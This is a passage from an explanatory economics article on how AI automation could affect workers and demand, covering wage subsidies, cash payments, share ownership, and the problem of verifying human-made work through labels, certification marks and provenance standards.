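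Governments could also let pensions and other cash benefits rise only with prices. These benefits' share of output would then fall by about 2 percentage points, more than enough to cover the deficit. But pensioners' incomes would fall behind everyone else's, and pensioners are the most likely to need a carer.

### Could demand collapse?

In a widely read scenario, the research firm Citrini predicted that AI would put so many white-collar employees out of work that the drop in their spending would cause a recession. Imas told Patel that a rise in unemployment is plausible but that a lasting fall in output would require unlikely conditions.

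Suppose output is $100 and automation cuts wages from $60 to $40. Owners' income rises from $40 to $60. Total spending falls only if the owners leave some of their extra $20 unspent and uninvested. Imas argues that for that to happen, they would have to reach a hard limit on what they wanted to buy and also stop investing. Patel finds it hard to imagine them refusing to build more data centres just when AI had become so productive.

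That is a good argument about total output, but it doesn't show that demand for human services would hold up. If laid-off workers stop eating out and the owners spend the money on data centres that robots build, the economy can grow while waiters lose their jobs.

Governments' response may depend on how fast the change happens. Imas thinks a sudden rise in unemployment of 2 or 3 percentage points would count as an emergency and bring quick help, as the pandemic did. If workers instead moved into worse-paid jobs over twenty years, as the telephone operators did, politicians might do little.

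### Paying people to keep working

Ozimek and Ben Glasner propose a wage subsidy. Suppose a family would pay 12 dollars an hour for a companion for an elderly parent, but nobody will do the job for less than 15. A subsidy of 4 dollars an hour makes the job possible, at a wage anywhere between 15 and 16 dollars. If the family would pay nothing for a human companion, the government would have to cover the entire wage. Ozimek thinks the human touch matters for policy because a subsidy can turn "some demand for work into much more demand for work" but can't do much if there is no demand.

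The effect of a wage subsidy depends on why people are out of work or poorly paid. If displaced workers will take any job at any wage, like the carers on 9 dollars an hour in the example, a subsidy of 5 dollars raises their pay to 14 dollars and creates no extra work. If many people have stopped working because wages are too low, some of the subsidy lowers the price to buyers, and employment rises. Subsidising 10 million full-time workers at 5 dollars an hour would cost 100 billion dollars a year, or about 0.3 per cent of American GDP. Covering the nearly 50 million workers in the sectors Imas has in mind would cost up to five times as much.

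Other proposals don't depend on demand for human work. The podcast Justified Posteriors describes two from the economist Ioana Marinescu. One combines longer unemployment benefits and retraining with wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone takes a worse-paid job. That proposal would have suited the telephone operators. The other would be a cash payment to everyone, funded by a small tax on the digital sector.

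Imas worries that people who depended on such payments would be at the mercy of whoever held power, and sees an advantage in giving them shares that they own outright. Choosing the shares is difficult because today's leading AI companies may not stay in the lead. Trammell responds that the government could raise money through a broad tax, buy shares and hand them out.

### When buyers can't tell

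A human premium benefits workers only if buyers can tell who did the work. Suppose a buyer values a human artist's portrait at 100 dollars and an AI portrait at 10. The artist charges 80 dollars and the AI portrait costs 1, so the buyer gains 20 dollars from hiring the artist and 9 from using AI. If one in eight portraits sold as human is secretly AI-made, a portrait sold as human is worth an average of 88.75 dollars to the buyer, a gain of only 8.75 after paying 80. The buyer then does better with the openly AI-made portrait, and honest artists lose the sale.

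Something similar has already happened to job applications. Stafford's *When trusted signals collapse* describes research on an online freelance market where a carefully tailored proposal used to show that the applicant had made an effort and could probably do the job. Once applicants could use AI to write their proposals, the proposals got better but revealed little about effort or skill.

AI can also make it easier to judge people. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, studied job applications and start-up pitches. They show that AI can lead evaluators to make more or fewer mistakes, depending on whether it helps non-experts or experts more. If an expert's pitch would score 8 without AI and a non-expert's 4, and AI raises both to 9, an investor can no longer tell them apart. If it raises the expert's to 10 and the non-expert's to 5, the difference becomes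 clearer.

This is a problem for Imas's view that human involvement will hold its value because it is scarce. Buyers have often judged human involvement by visible signs, such as a thoughtful letter or a personal comment on an essay, and AI can produce those in unlimited quantities. Cowgill and colleagues measured how well evaluators recognise ability, which is easier than recognising human work because an able person's later results eventually show their ability, while a buyer may never find out whether a person or an AI wrote a letter.

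In-person services are much less exposed to AI passing as human. A parent can see that a nanny is human, and a concert audience can see that the musicians are. The risk is greatest for writing, art, recorded music, and tutoring or therapy over the internet, where AI can imitate text, voices and faces. Even in person, a worker may not be giving their own thought and attention. For example, a doctor could read out comforting words that an AI had written, and patients who wanted the doctor's own thoughts would not know.

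### Certificates and labels

Most labelling rules deal with machine work and don't certify human work. The European Union's AI Act sets out duties to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious, and to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. It also requires publishers to disclose AI-written text about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. China has required both visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated content since September 2025. A Californian law in force since 2019 forbids using an undisclosed bot to deceive people online in order to sell them something.

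Such rules help honest sellers, but a missing label doesn't prove that a person did the work. The seller may have removed the marker, broken the rule or used software from a company that ignores it. Under the European exemption, readers could also pay for an unlabelled article that AI wrote and an editor only checked.

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" certification mark for books in 2025. Authors declare that a person wrote the text, apart from minor help such as spelling checks, and sign a licence to use the mark. The licence gives the Guild grounds to act against a false claim, but the mark relies on the author's word.

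Content Credentials, a technical standard for digital files, provide stronger evidence, but of how a file was made. They attach a signed record of the device or program that created the file and of later edits. A photographer can use them to show that a picture came from a particular camera, but the picture could still be a photograph of an AI image on a screen. A similar record for a novel could show that someone typed every word, but not that the typist composed the text.

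Checks can deter cheating even if they catch only a few cheats. The dishonest seller in the portrait example makes 79 dollars on each fake. If an inspector exposes one fake in a hundred, and an exposed seller loses 10,000 dollars of future business, each fake costs the seller 100 dollars on average, which is more than it earns. This deters an established artist with that much business to lose, but not someone who can reopen under a new name the next day. Buyers may therefore prefer sellers with long-standing reputations, which would make it harder for displaced workers to start selling human work.

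PulseAugur's *AI governance should treat human-provenance verification as labor infrastructure* summarises a proposal to treat verification that work was done by a human as infrastructure for the labour market. A shared system could spare newcomers the years it takes to build a reputation. Its designers would also have to decide how much human work is enough. For example, parents who pay for a tutor's attention gain little from a certificate that a human tutor was present if the tutor spends the hour reading out an AI's suggestions.
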